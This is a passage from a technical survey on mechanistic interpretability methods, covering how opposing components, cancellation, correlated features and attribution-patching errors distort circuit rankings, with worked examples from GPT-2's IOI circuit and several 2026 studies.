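Whether X<sub>2</sub> counts as important depends on the question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes popular explanation methods for giving nonzero importance to suppressors, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for a variable unrelated to a disease may wrongly conclude the model is untrustworthy. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) takes a similar view, but notes that a highly accurate model may exploit such variables. Circuit research aims to identify what the model uses, so a list that omits X<sub>2</sub> is incomplete.

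Interventions can find a suppressor that correlation misses. Suppose a model predicts y as X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub> and its score is minus the mean squared error. A researcher removes a variable by setting it to its average, which is zero.

| Variables in place | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | s | 0 |
| X<sub>1</sub> only | s + d | −1 |
| X<sub>2</sub> only | −d | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

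Removing X<sub>2</sub> from the intact model lowers performance by 1, so a removal test detects it. Its restoration effect is −1, because without X<sub>1</sub> it only adds noise. Its average effect over fair coin flips is therefore zero, as it was for XOR.

An opposing component lowers the behavior's score in the intact model, so removing it raises the score. Its effect may be large and easy to measure, but it also makes the components it opposes look weaker. The best-studied examples are the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10.

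### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why a trained model would contain a head that lowers the right answer. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and found that it mainly does one thing:

1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
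3. The head lowers the word's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", components before head 10.7 predict "love". Head 10.7 lowers that prediction, which makes "war" more probable. On the IOI task, the right answer is a copied word, so the same mechanism lowers its probability.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution.

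Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions across ordinary text, so "negative" describes only its effect on a particular task. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. Researchers have not settled whether training produces such heads because they correct overconfidence, because they stop naive copying, or for some other reason.

Copy suppression also causes self-repair. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the change in each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. These heads can also compensate for each other, because head 11.10 responds less to a prediction that head 10.7 has already lowered.

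### How opposition hides the name movers

The name movers write the answer, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing any one of them does little damage, or even helps.

| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 |
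| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 |

Head 9.9 can raise the logit difference by 2.575 on the altered prompt, but removing it from the intact model lowers it by only 0.294. The rest of the model compensates for nearly 90% of the larger effect. Some of this compensation may come from backups and the other name movers, and the rest from weaker opposition.

In the intact model, head 10.7 has a removal effect of −1.25, so it does harm. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three name movers, its removal effect was +0.27, so it helped. The difference, 1.52, is the interaction between head 10.7 and the name movers. The separate interactions of all eight backup heads with the name movers sum to only 1.06.

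A positive interaction is therefore not enough to identify a backup. Removing the name movers takes away the prediction that head 10.7 suppresses, but the head never performs their function. Copy suppression also suggests why the head might start to help. If "Mary" is no longer the leading prediction, the head may lower "John" instead.

Opposition also masks some of the importance of heads earlier in the circuit. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 from the intact model lowers performance by 1.21. Its interaction with head 10.7 is 0.63, so removing it after head 10.7 would lower performance by 1.84. Head 8.6 helps the name movers find "Mary", and the negative name movers suppress "Mary" more when the model predicts it more strongly. Without head 8.6, each negative name mover does half as much harm.

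This dependence is a chain, like the one between the induction and S-inhibition heads. But the interaction here is positive rather than negative, because removing head 8.6 reduces the harm from the negative name movers instead of reducing a benefit.

### Why removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Whole groups of components can also oppose each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and measured every combination.

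| Circuit heads | Other heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Removed | 1.44 |
| Removed | In place | 4.75 |
| Removed | Removed | 3.68 |

Removing all the heads does less damage than removing only the circuit. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it. The interaction between the two groups does:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52.

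The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but once it is removed they push the model toward the wrong name, so removing them as well recovers 1.08.

The final logit differences make this less surprising. The intact model's average is about 3.56, according to the original IOI study. Removing every head leaves a difference near zero, as expected when no head carries information about this prompt's names. Removing only the circuit leaves about −1.2, a preference for "John".

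These results make it hard to state what share of the behavior the circuit produces, because the share depends on the order of removal. Removing the circuit first causes a drop of 4.75, or 129% of the total of 3.68. Removing it after the other heads causes a drop of only 2.24, or 61%. The other heads' average contribution over the two orders is just 0.18 because their help in one context nearly cancels their harm in the other, so the average alone would make them seem unimportant.

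### The paired ablations in a jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly (2026) provide a useful example for learning to interpret interactions in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to recognize jets (sprays of particles from a collider) that come from top quarks. They then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured how much the logit difference between "top quark" and "background" fell on top-quark jets.

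Removing head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) worsens performance by 1.49 on average over five training runs, but removing L0H1 and L0H2 together worsens it by only 0.73. Taken at face value, removing L0H2 after L0H1 recovers about 0.76, so L0H2 hurts performance once L0H1 is gone. Yet L0H2 helps in the intact model, where removing it alone worsens performance by 0.73.

Rai and Ganguly call this pair redundant because the joint loss is 1.51 below the sum of the single losses. Redundancy would put the joint loss above that sum. A chain can't explain the result either, because in a pure chain the joint loss equals the larger single loss, and here it is smaller. The word "redundancy" therefore obscures that one component appears to help when the other is present and harm when the other is removed.

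There may be a simpler explanation. The published sums for all 15 pairs of six heads determine each head's single loss in that experiment. In every pair from the same layer, the joint loss equals the smaller of the two single losses.

| Pair | Single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.513, 0.732 | 0.732 |
| L1H3, L1H0 | 1.499, 0.738 | 0.738 |
| L1H3, L1H1 | 1.499, 0.638 | 0.638 |
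| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.738, 0.638 | 0.638 |

None of the 11 pairs from different layers has this property. Four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. More plausibly, switching off the second head in a layer switched the first one back on, so only one head was missing. If so, the same-layer results are not evidence of redundancy or harm. This is an inference from the numbers, and a rerun that confirmed both heads were off would settle it.

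### Cancellation inside an average

Most component scores are averages over many prompts, so a score can hide effects of opposite sign even when no other component opposes the one being scored. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the mean is precise. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts exceeds the absolute value of its mean. Backup head 10.2 has a mean effect of 0.126, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. If its effects are roughly normally distributed, the head hurts performance on about 40% of prompts.

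One remedy is to take absolute values before averaging:

|mean of the effects| ≤ mean of the |effects|.

For head 10.2, again assuming a normal distribution, this raises the score from 0.13 to about 0.41. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) averages absolute values in its gradient estimates so that opposite effects on different prompts do not cancel. But random variation doesn't cancel either. A component whose effects have mean zero and standard deviation σ scores about 0.8σ, so a noisy component can outrank one with a small but consistent effect.

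Absolute values don't help if an effect is rare. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to a particular name in the IOI task. In one of their datasets, which has 120 prompt pairs, an effect of 1.2 on a single pair would add only 0.01 to the average. Finding such a component requires scores for separate groups of prompts.

Dividing by a difference between averages can also distort a score. Rai and Ganguly divide each head's patching effect by the difference between the mean clean score, 0.021, and the mean altered score, 0.089. These means are probably so small because half of the test jets come from top quarks and half do not, and the two kinds have logit differences of opposite sign. The divisor is −0.068, so L0H1's normalized score of +4.25 corresponds to a fall of 0.29 in the mean logit difference. Separate averages for the two kinds of jet would be easier to interpret.

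Effects can also cancel across token positions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output at all positions at once, which gives the net effect. If effects at different positions add, a head that helps by 1 at the last position and hurts by 1 at an earlier one would score zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by treating each position as a separate component, though this multiplies the number of candidates by the length of the prompt.

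A component can also cancel itself through different paths. It has a direct effect through what it writes to the output, and an indirect effect through later components that respond to it:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

In one experiment, Kramár and colleagues found two neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, because later layers cancelled most of the direct effects. Measuring direct effects separately takes little compute, but it can't replace measuring total effects, because components that act only through others, including every component at an earlier token position, have no direct effect.

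### Ranking by sign or by magnitude

Where opposing components rank depends on whether a researcher sorts the average effects by signed value or by absolute size. Head 10.7 ranks last of all 144 heads by signed removal effect, but first by absolute size.

A signed ranking suits a researcher who wants to find the components that push the score up. The resulting circuit leaves out components that push the score down, so it may score higher than the full model, which makes it a poor description of how the model behaves. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for components with positive effects will not give faithful explanations.

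Ranking by magnitude keeps the opposing components, so it is better for describing the whole mechanism. The researcher has to record the signs separately, because head 10.7 (−1.25) and S-inhibition head 8.6 (+1.21) end up next to each other. The MIB benchmark uses both kinds of ranking, for different measures. Neither can recover a component whose average effect is close to zero, such as backup head 9.0.

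### When a gradient misses a component

Attribution patching adds its own errors. It uses the gradient at one point to predict the effect of a replacement, and Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this can make an important component look unimportant.

The first is saturation, which is common in attention. A head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from other positions, and a softmax function turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. When a single key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the input to this curve falls from 6 to −2, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the change estimated from the gradient is only −0.02.

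Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys that substantially changed the attention weights when replaced.

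The other failure occurs when a component's effects along different paths nearly cancel, because a small error on one path can then greatly change the estimated total. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

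The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the results, with a small correction for the component's own layer. If the indirect path in this example runs through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives 1.00, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The other ten estimates stay at 0.01, so the score is

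(1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10.

The match with the true total is a coincidence, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom. GradDrop needs about one backward pass per layer. It helps most with single prompt pairs, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\* and add a statistical bound on the effects it may still miss.

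### Second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change in a component's activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that activation, then

effect = g · δ + ½ δ<sup>⊤</sup>Hδ + remainder.

Attribution patching uses only the first term, g · δ. The second term accounts for how the slope changes over the step δ. One extra backward pass can compute this second term without storing the whole matrix H.

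Their clearest example is previous-token head 4.11 in the IOI circuit, which they label a duplicate-token head.

| Method | Effect of head 4.11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With second-order correction | 0.404 | 12 |

A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching would narrowly miss this head. The correction puts it in the top 26, although its corrected effect is still only about half the exact effect.

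A single correction can't fully fix the error caused by saturation, because a flat curve has little curvature as well as little slope. In the attention example, the true change is −0.88, and a single correction only changes the prediction from −0.02 to −0.10. Splitting the move into four steps and correcting each one gives −0.95.

The correction can also overshoot. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, Zhang and Wang found that one correction raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In GPT-2 small, the error fell from 18% to 12% with one correction and to 3% with five steps.

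Zhang and Wang argue that earlier fixes were incomplete because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, not from the curvature at the component. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison, so the evidence doesn't show which method misses fewer components.

They also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. The score for head 4.11 is 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. But calculating the score requires the correction term, so flagging a component takes about as much computation as correcting it. They count two backward passes per head and prompt for a corrected estimate. Exact patching takes one forward pass, so it seems the better option for a short list of doubtful heads.

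The correction also estimates only the exact effect of changing one component. When components i and j change together, there are further second-order interaction terms of the form δ<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>H<sub>ij</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>, which the correction omits. Even a perfect version would therefore give name mover 9.6 a negative removal effect, because exact patching does.

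## Components whose activity is correlated

Components can be hard to tell apart when they are active on the same prompts. If the activity of two features always rises and falls together, a score based on activity will be about the same for both, even if the model uses only one of them.

### Where the correlation comes from

Attention heads often read the same token. All three name movers in the IOI circuit attend to "Mary", for example.

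Learned features may also be correlated because one concept is split across several of them. Researchers usually obtain these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds may split the same concept differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares two autoencoders in two ways. For each feature in one, it scores the best single match in the other and also replacements built from up to eight features.

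Components can also share an upstream source without sharing a function. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, lists a common input and a common bias toward certain positions among the possible sources.

Some correlation is due to chance. Fan and Lv simulated 1,000 independent variables with 60 observations and still found strong correlations. In such a sample, the largest of the roughly 500,000 pairwise correlations is typically about 0.57.

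### Scores that depend on activity

Correlations, probes and differences between group averages all depend on how activations vary across prompts. (A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts something from activations.) Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that one generally cannot determine what an intervention will do from scores like these.

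If two features X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are equal on every prompt, the functions X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and 100X<sub>1</sub> − 99X<sub>2</sub> all give the same outputs. But raising X<sub>1</sub> alone by 1 raises the output by 1, 0 or 100, respectively. More prompts would not show which function the model computes, but an intervention would, and so would a gradient, because the gradient is calculated from the model's own computation.

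Guo and colleagues zeroed single autoencoder features in four language models and compared the effect on the output with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a probe. When the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly 91–97% of the time and the probe 17–35% of the time. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read only the last token position, and in three of the models it predicted practically no effect for about a third of the selected features. Most of those features were never active at that position, so correlation between features only partly explains the probe's failure.

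*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a biology model. It ranked 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known relationships between genes. Flattening the attention of the top five heads left the model's prediction score at 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. That drop is tiny, and removing every head in one layer had no effect, so the score may be too insensitive to rank heads by importance.

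### How correlation distorts a ranking

Fan and Lv describe three difficulties for marginal screening. Correlation can cause it to rank irrelevant variables highly, and cancellation can cause it to miss relevant ones. Collinearity, meaning strong correlation among the candidate variables, also makes it hard to choose between them.

One of their simulations shows how much correlation can raise the scores of irrelevant variables. Three of 1,000 variables have a coefficient of 5, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Each relevant variable then has a marginal score of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and each irrelevant one has 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Without correlation, the scores would be 5 and 0. When screening selected 19 variables using 20 observations, the selection included all three relevant variables in 8.5% of datasets, compared with 20.5% without correlation.

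With 70 observations and a list of 69, it kept all three in 97% of datasets despite the correlation. Because every pair is equally correlated, the shared part raises all the scores by similar amounts and mostly preserves their order. Uneven correlations are more harmful because they raise the ranking of only some irrelevant variables.

Correlation also lengthens the list of variables that pass a threshold. In their later review, Fan and Lv give a bound on the length of this list, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix. For m standardized variables that all have correlation ρ with one another, this eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A block of 100 features correlated at 0.9 raises it from 1 to about 90. If one feature in the block is relevant, nearly all of them may pass.

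### Two features correlated at 0.99

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. The model uses only the first, so the behavior's score is

Y = X<sub>1</sub> + e,

where e stands for everything else that varies between prompts and also has variance 1. The marginal scores, measured as covariances with Y, are 1 and 0.99.

A regression on both features has the right answer on average, but its estimates are imprecise. Correlation r between two variables multiplies the variance of each coefficient by the variance inflation factor,

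1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.

With 100 prompts, the standard error grows from 0.10 to 0.71. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, but estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 again takes about 5,000 prompts, or about 50,000 at a correlation of 0.999. If the features are exact copies, no number of prompts is enough.

| Measure | Feature 1 (used) | Feature 2 (not used) |
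|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | 1 | 0.99 |
| Joint coefficient and standard error, 100 prompts | 1 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 0.71 |
| Removal effect on a prompt where both features equal 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing each feature in turn on a single prompt distinguishes the two. Setting the first to its average of 0 lowers the score by 1, and doing the same to the second changes nothing. This assumes that neither feature feeds into the other. If the first were a downstream copy of the second, removing the second would lower the score too.

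But removal puts the model in an unusual state. The difference between the two features normally has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Removing one while the other stays at 1 creates a difference of 1, or about seven standard deviations. This is harmless in this linear example, but later layers of a real network may respond to such a combination in ways that never occur on ordinary prompts.

A less disruptive replacement would draw a new value for X<sub>1</sub> from those it normally takes when X<sub>2</sub> has its current value. This keeps the model in a normal state, but X<sub>1</sub> typically changes by only about 0.2, so the experiment measures only the small contribution X<sub>1</sub> makes beyond that of X<sub>2</sub>.

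Guo and colleagues found a limit of this kind when they pushed activations along a feature's direction. Gradient predictions stayed close to the real effects for small pushes and usually had the right sign for pushes as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half.

### When the model uses both features

Now let the model use both features equally:

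Y = 0.5X<sub>1</sub> + 0.5X<sub>2</sub> + e.

On a prompt where both features equal 1, removing either one lowers the score by 0.5, so removing them one at a time identifies both. A lasso regression on the same activations may keep only one. If the features were exact copies, the coefficient pairs (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) would give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the lasso objective would not favor any of them. Ridge regression would give the equal split, because it penalizes squared coefficients.

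At a correlation of 0.99, sampling noise decides. Suppose the marginal scores in one sample are 1.00 and 0.98, and the penalty shrinks a lone variable's coefficient by 0.1. Feature 1 alone gets a coefficient of 0.90. What feature 1 leaves unexplained then has an association with feature 2 of

0.98 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.089.

This is below the penalty of 0.1, so the lasso drops feature 2. In another sample, the scores could be reversed, and the lasso would keep feature 2 instead. With 100 prompts, it drops one of the two in about half of all samples.

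Circuit methods that use such penalties have the same problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns circuits of autoencoder features with a sparsity penalty. It reports that 82.2% of the coefficients are below 0.01 and concludes that only a small subset of features contributes substantially. In ablation tests, its circuit performed about as well as one found through interventions, which is evidence that the selected features matter. The result is weaker evidence that the other features are unimportant, because a near-copy of a selected feature could also have a coefficient near zero.

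*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar penalty to find the features behind a probe's output. It then ablates the top 16 and compares the effect with that of ablating 16 features chosen by gradient or at random. Comparison with a random set can show that the chosen features matter more than most, but not that they matter more than their near-copies.

### Ties and arbitrary choices

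A ranking can also depend on arbitrary choices when components have tied scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied two transformers that predict the next step of short formal proofs, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They counted each head's connections in the extracted circuits, listed the ten heads with the most connections for each model, and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

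This overlap averaged 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties in list order, which favors the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to about 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

These ties came from counting connections, not from correlated activity. Near-duplicates rarely tie exactly, but sampling noise can order them just as arbitrarily. A separate analysis scored individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff. The overlap between the models' top ten heads was 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance, which also suggests that the models share few important heads, though the scoring method differs. Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies report their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline. Repeating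 the selection on resampled prompts would reveal near-ties as well.

### Using co-activation to propose groups

Correlated activity is still a useful clue about which components belong together. Xu used it to propose groups of heads and then tested them by ablation:

1. On each of 2,000 prompts, record whether each head's strongest attention weight is above or below its median.
2. Estimate how strongly each pair of heads is linked after adjusting for all the others.
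3. Cluster the heads by the strength of these links and choose one cluster to test.
4. Set the outputs of that cluster to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

The table shows how much each ablation raised the model's prediction loss, so positive numbers mean damage.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Cluster removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
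| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu accepts the first four clusters, though the 25-head one only weakly, and rejects the last, which is from OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The cluster came from prompts with similar routing, and the link between routing and head activity was stronger than in random divisions of the prompts. But removing the cluster improved predictions on those prompts, and even more on the others.

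The case for rejecting the cluster is not clear-cut. On the prompts that produced the cluster, removing it lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria. The loss could still improve because it depends on the correct token's logit relative to the other logits. As with the negative name movers, a group that hurts performance on one set of prompts may still do something systematic.

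The four successes are also limited as evidence. Five random sets give only a rough estimate of normal variation, and Xu used existing labels of the heads' functions to help choose which clusters to test. The results therefore do not show how often co-activation alone would identify an important group.

Heads with different roles can be active together, as in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers, the top eight repeatedly included both backup heads and head 10.7, which opposes the name movers.

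### Claiming the group

When the data cannot separate the effects of a group's members, it is safer to claim that the group matters than that a particular member does. In the example with 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the two joint coefficients has a standard error of 1.41, but their sum has a standard error of only 0.10. The errors nearly cancel in the sum because an overestimate of one coefficient comes with an underestimate of the other.

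One option is to cluster the candidates before scoring them. Fan and Lv suggest grouping highly correlated variables and replacing each group with a few weakly correlated combinations. For two standardized features, the average and the difference are uncorrelated. The data can measure the effect of the average well, but not the effect of the difference.

Group selection keeps the original variables but selects them in whole groups. Fan and Lv propose screening variables in groups of, say, five, which reduces the chance of discarding an important one. The group lasso penalizes a group's coefficients jointly, so its variables enter or leave the model together.

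With multi-resolution tests, researchers can make each claim as specific as the data allow. They test a large group of components first, split the group if it matters to the behavior, and continue until they don't have enough evidence to distinguish the parts. The result may be a single head in one place and a cluster of 20 features in another. Running many such tests requires a correction for false positives.

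Interventions work well on whole groups of correlated components. Setting both near-duplicates to 0 keeps their difference at its normal value of 0, whereas removing only one creates the seven-standard-deviation gap. After removing the group, a researcher can test its members one at a time and name individual components if their effects clearly differ.

Groups based on meaning need the same test. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) automatically merges related features in a circuit into "supernodes". In a circuit that links Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, Austin, the supernodes resemble groups that people made by hand. But this resemblance does not show that each group matters, and features with related meanings are not always hard to separate.

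A positive group test shows only that at least one member matters. A negative result is also ambiguous if the group contains components with opposing effects. For example, a cluster containing both a name mover and head 10.7 could have a joint effect near zero even though both heads have large effects.

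## Searching for components jointly

A test of a whole group shows whether anything in it matters, but a researcher must first decide which groups to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. With 1,000 prompt pairs, measuring every pair of heads takes about 10 million runs of the model, and measuring every triple takes another 487 million. The model's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. There are about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to choose 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, which is too many to test.

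Joint methods make the search feasible by assuming something about where the important sets are. Some start from components that a researcher has already found. Others remove components at random and fit a model to the results. Still others look for a few strong interactions, or use gradient descent to learn which set to select.

### Screening again after each selection

The simplest repair for marginal screening is to repeat it. Fan and Lv's iterative version works as follows:

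1. Rank the candidates by marginal score and shortlist the highest.
2. Fit a penalized regression to the shortlist and keep the variables it selects.
3. Subtract the fitted values from the response, which leaves the residuals.
4. Screen the remaining candidates against the residuals, and repeat until the list is long enough.

In an earlier example with true coefficients (2, 1, 0), the marginal scores were 1.5, 0 and 0.8, so the irrelevant third variable ranked above the relevant second one. If the first round keeps only the first variable, regressing y on it leaves residuals of 0.5X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub>. The second variable scores 0.75 against these residuals and the third scores 0.2, so the next round correctly selects the second.

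If the first round had also kept the third variable, the next round would still add the second, but the third would stay on the list. The procedure in *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* refits the whole list after each round, so it can also drop variables.

Conditional screening starts from a set of variables the researcher already trusts. It regresses y on this set plus one candidate at a time, and ranks the candidates by their coefficients. In the example, conditioning on the first variable gives the second a coefficient of 1, its true value, and the third a coefficient of 0.24. But conditioning on the third variable leaves the second variable's coefficient at 0, so a wrong starting set can hide a relevant variable.

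The PC-simple algorithm of Bühlmann and colleagues instead starts with all the variables and uses partial correlations to determine which ones to remove. A partial correlation measures the association between a candidate and y that remains after adjusting both for other variables.

1. Drop every variable whose correlation with y is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
2. Drop any survivor whose partial correlation with y is indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for some other survivor.
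3. Repeat with adjustments for two survivors, then three, and so on, until too few variables remain for a larger adjustment.

With 30 surviving components, adjusting each one for every set of three others takes 109,620 tests. These tests need only arithmetic on recorded data, so they require no more runs of the model.

PC-simple solves the earlier example where the lasso failed, with marginal scores of 1.25, −0.5 and 0.4. With a little noise and enough data, it keeps all three variables until it adjusts for two at a time. The third variable's partial correlation is then zero, so PC-simple removes it. In the example with scores 1.5, 0 and 0.8, however, PC-simple permanently discards the second variable at the first step. Its guarantee depends on the no-cancellation condition, whereas iterative screening can recover a variable that the first round missed.

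### Conditional co-ablation

In a network, a researcher can condition on known components by removing them. The conditional co-ablation method of Gong and colleagues takes a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and looks for heads that become more important without it. For each remaining head u, the procedure is:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record the change in every output logit.
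2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record the further change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model. A shift that affects all logits equally counts as zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score does not use the right answer, so the method needs no labels.

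Before the method measures sizes, the difference between the two changes equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain u and at least one member of S. Two runs per candidate therefore capture interactions of every order between u and the primary set, without separating one interaction from another. The IOI task needs 283 runs per prompt, compared with 567 to measure only the pair interactions. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

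In the main test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by each score. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the eight documented backups ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Score | Model state | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the removal effect | Intact | 0.603 |
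| Gradient score with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the removal effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the removal effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two removal effects | Both | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's score before and after removing the name movers, since the gradient score does almost as well when researchers measure how much it grows. Scoring heads only after the removal works less well because heads that were already important also score high.

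The 0.665 is the best result for an attribution score on the intact model, but co-activation with the name movers, described earlier, is also measured on the intact model and reached 0.93. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so even a score with a high AUC can rank many non-backups near the top. The top eight heads by conditional co-ablation include four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include about six.

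Some of the other selected heads may also compensate. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead.

The result depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the backups do not respond to just any damage of that size. Removing a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

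The method therefore needs a mostly correct primary set from another source. If that source is a ranking of removal effects, it may miss primary components such as name mover 9.6, which has a negative removal effect.

Evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested 12 combinations of primary sets and prompt templates, comparing each head's growth with how much of the loss it repaired on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 combinations but averaged only 0.12.

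They also removed four induction heads from each of eight other models, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. In every model, removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing the ten heads chosen by the effect of removing each head alone did even more. Averaged across model families, conditional co-ablation's choices did 6.70 times as much damage as random heads, and those of the gradient score with GradDrop did 6.86 times as much. One model accounted for much of both averages.

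### Regression on random subsets

A researcher without a primary set can remove components at random and fit a statistical model to the resulting scores. The basic version is COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues described earlier. It fits a separate ordinary least squares regression for each prompt or image and uses each component's coefficient as that component's score.

The fitted scores can predict the effects of ablations well in language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors and used 200,000 runs, each with a random 2.5% of the vectors set to zero. On short stories, the scores' predictions for new ablations had an average correlation of 0.85 with the actual results. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlation was 0.66. On a small image classifier, using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation only from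 about 0.70 to 0.65.

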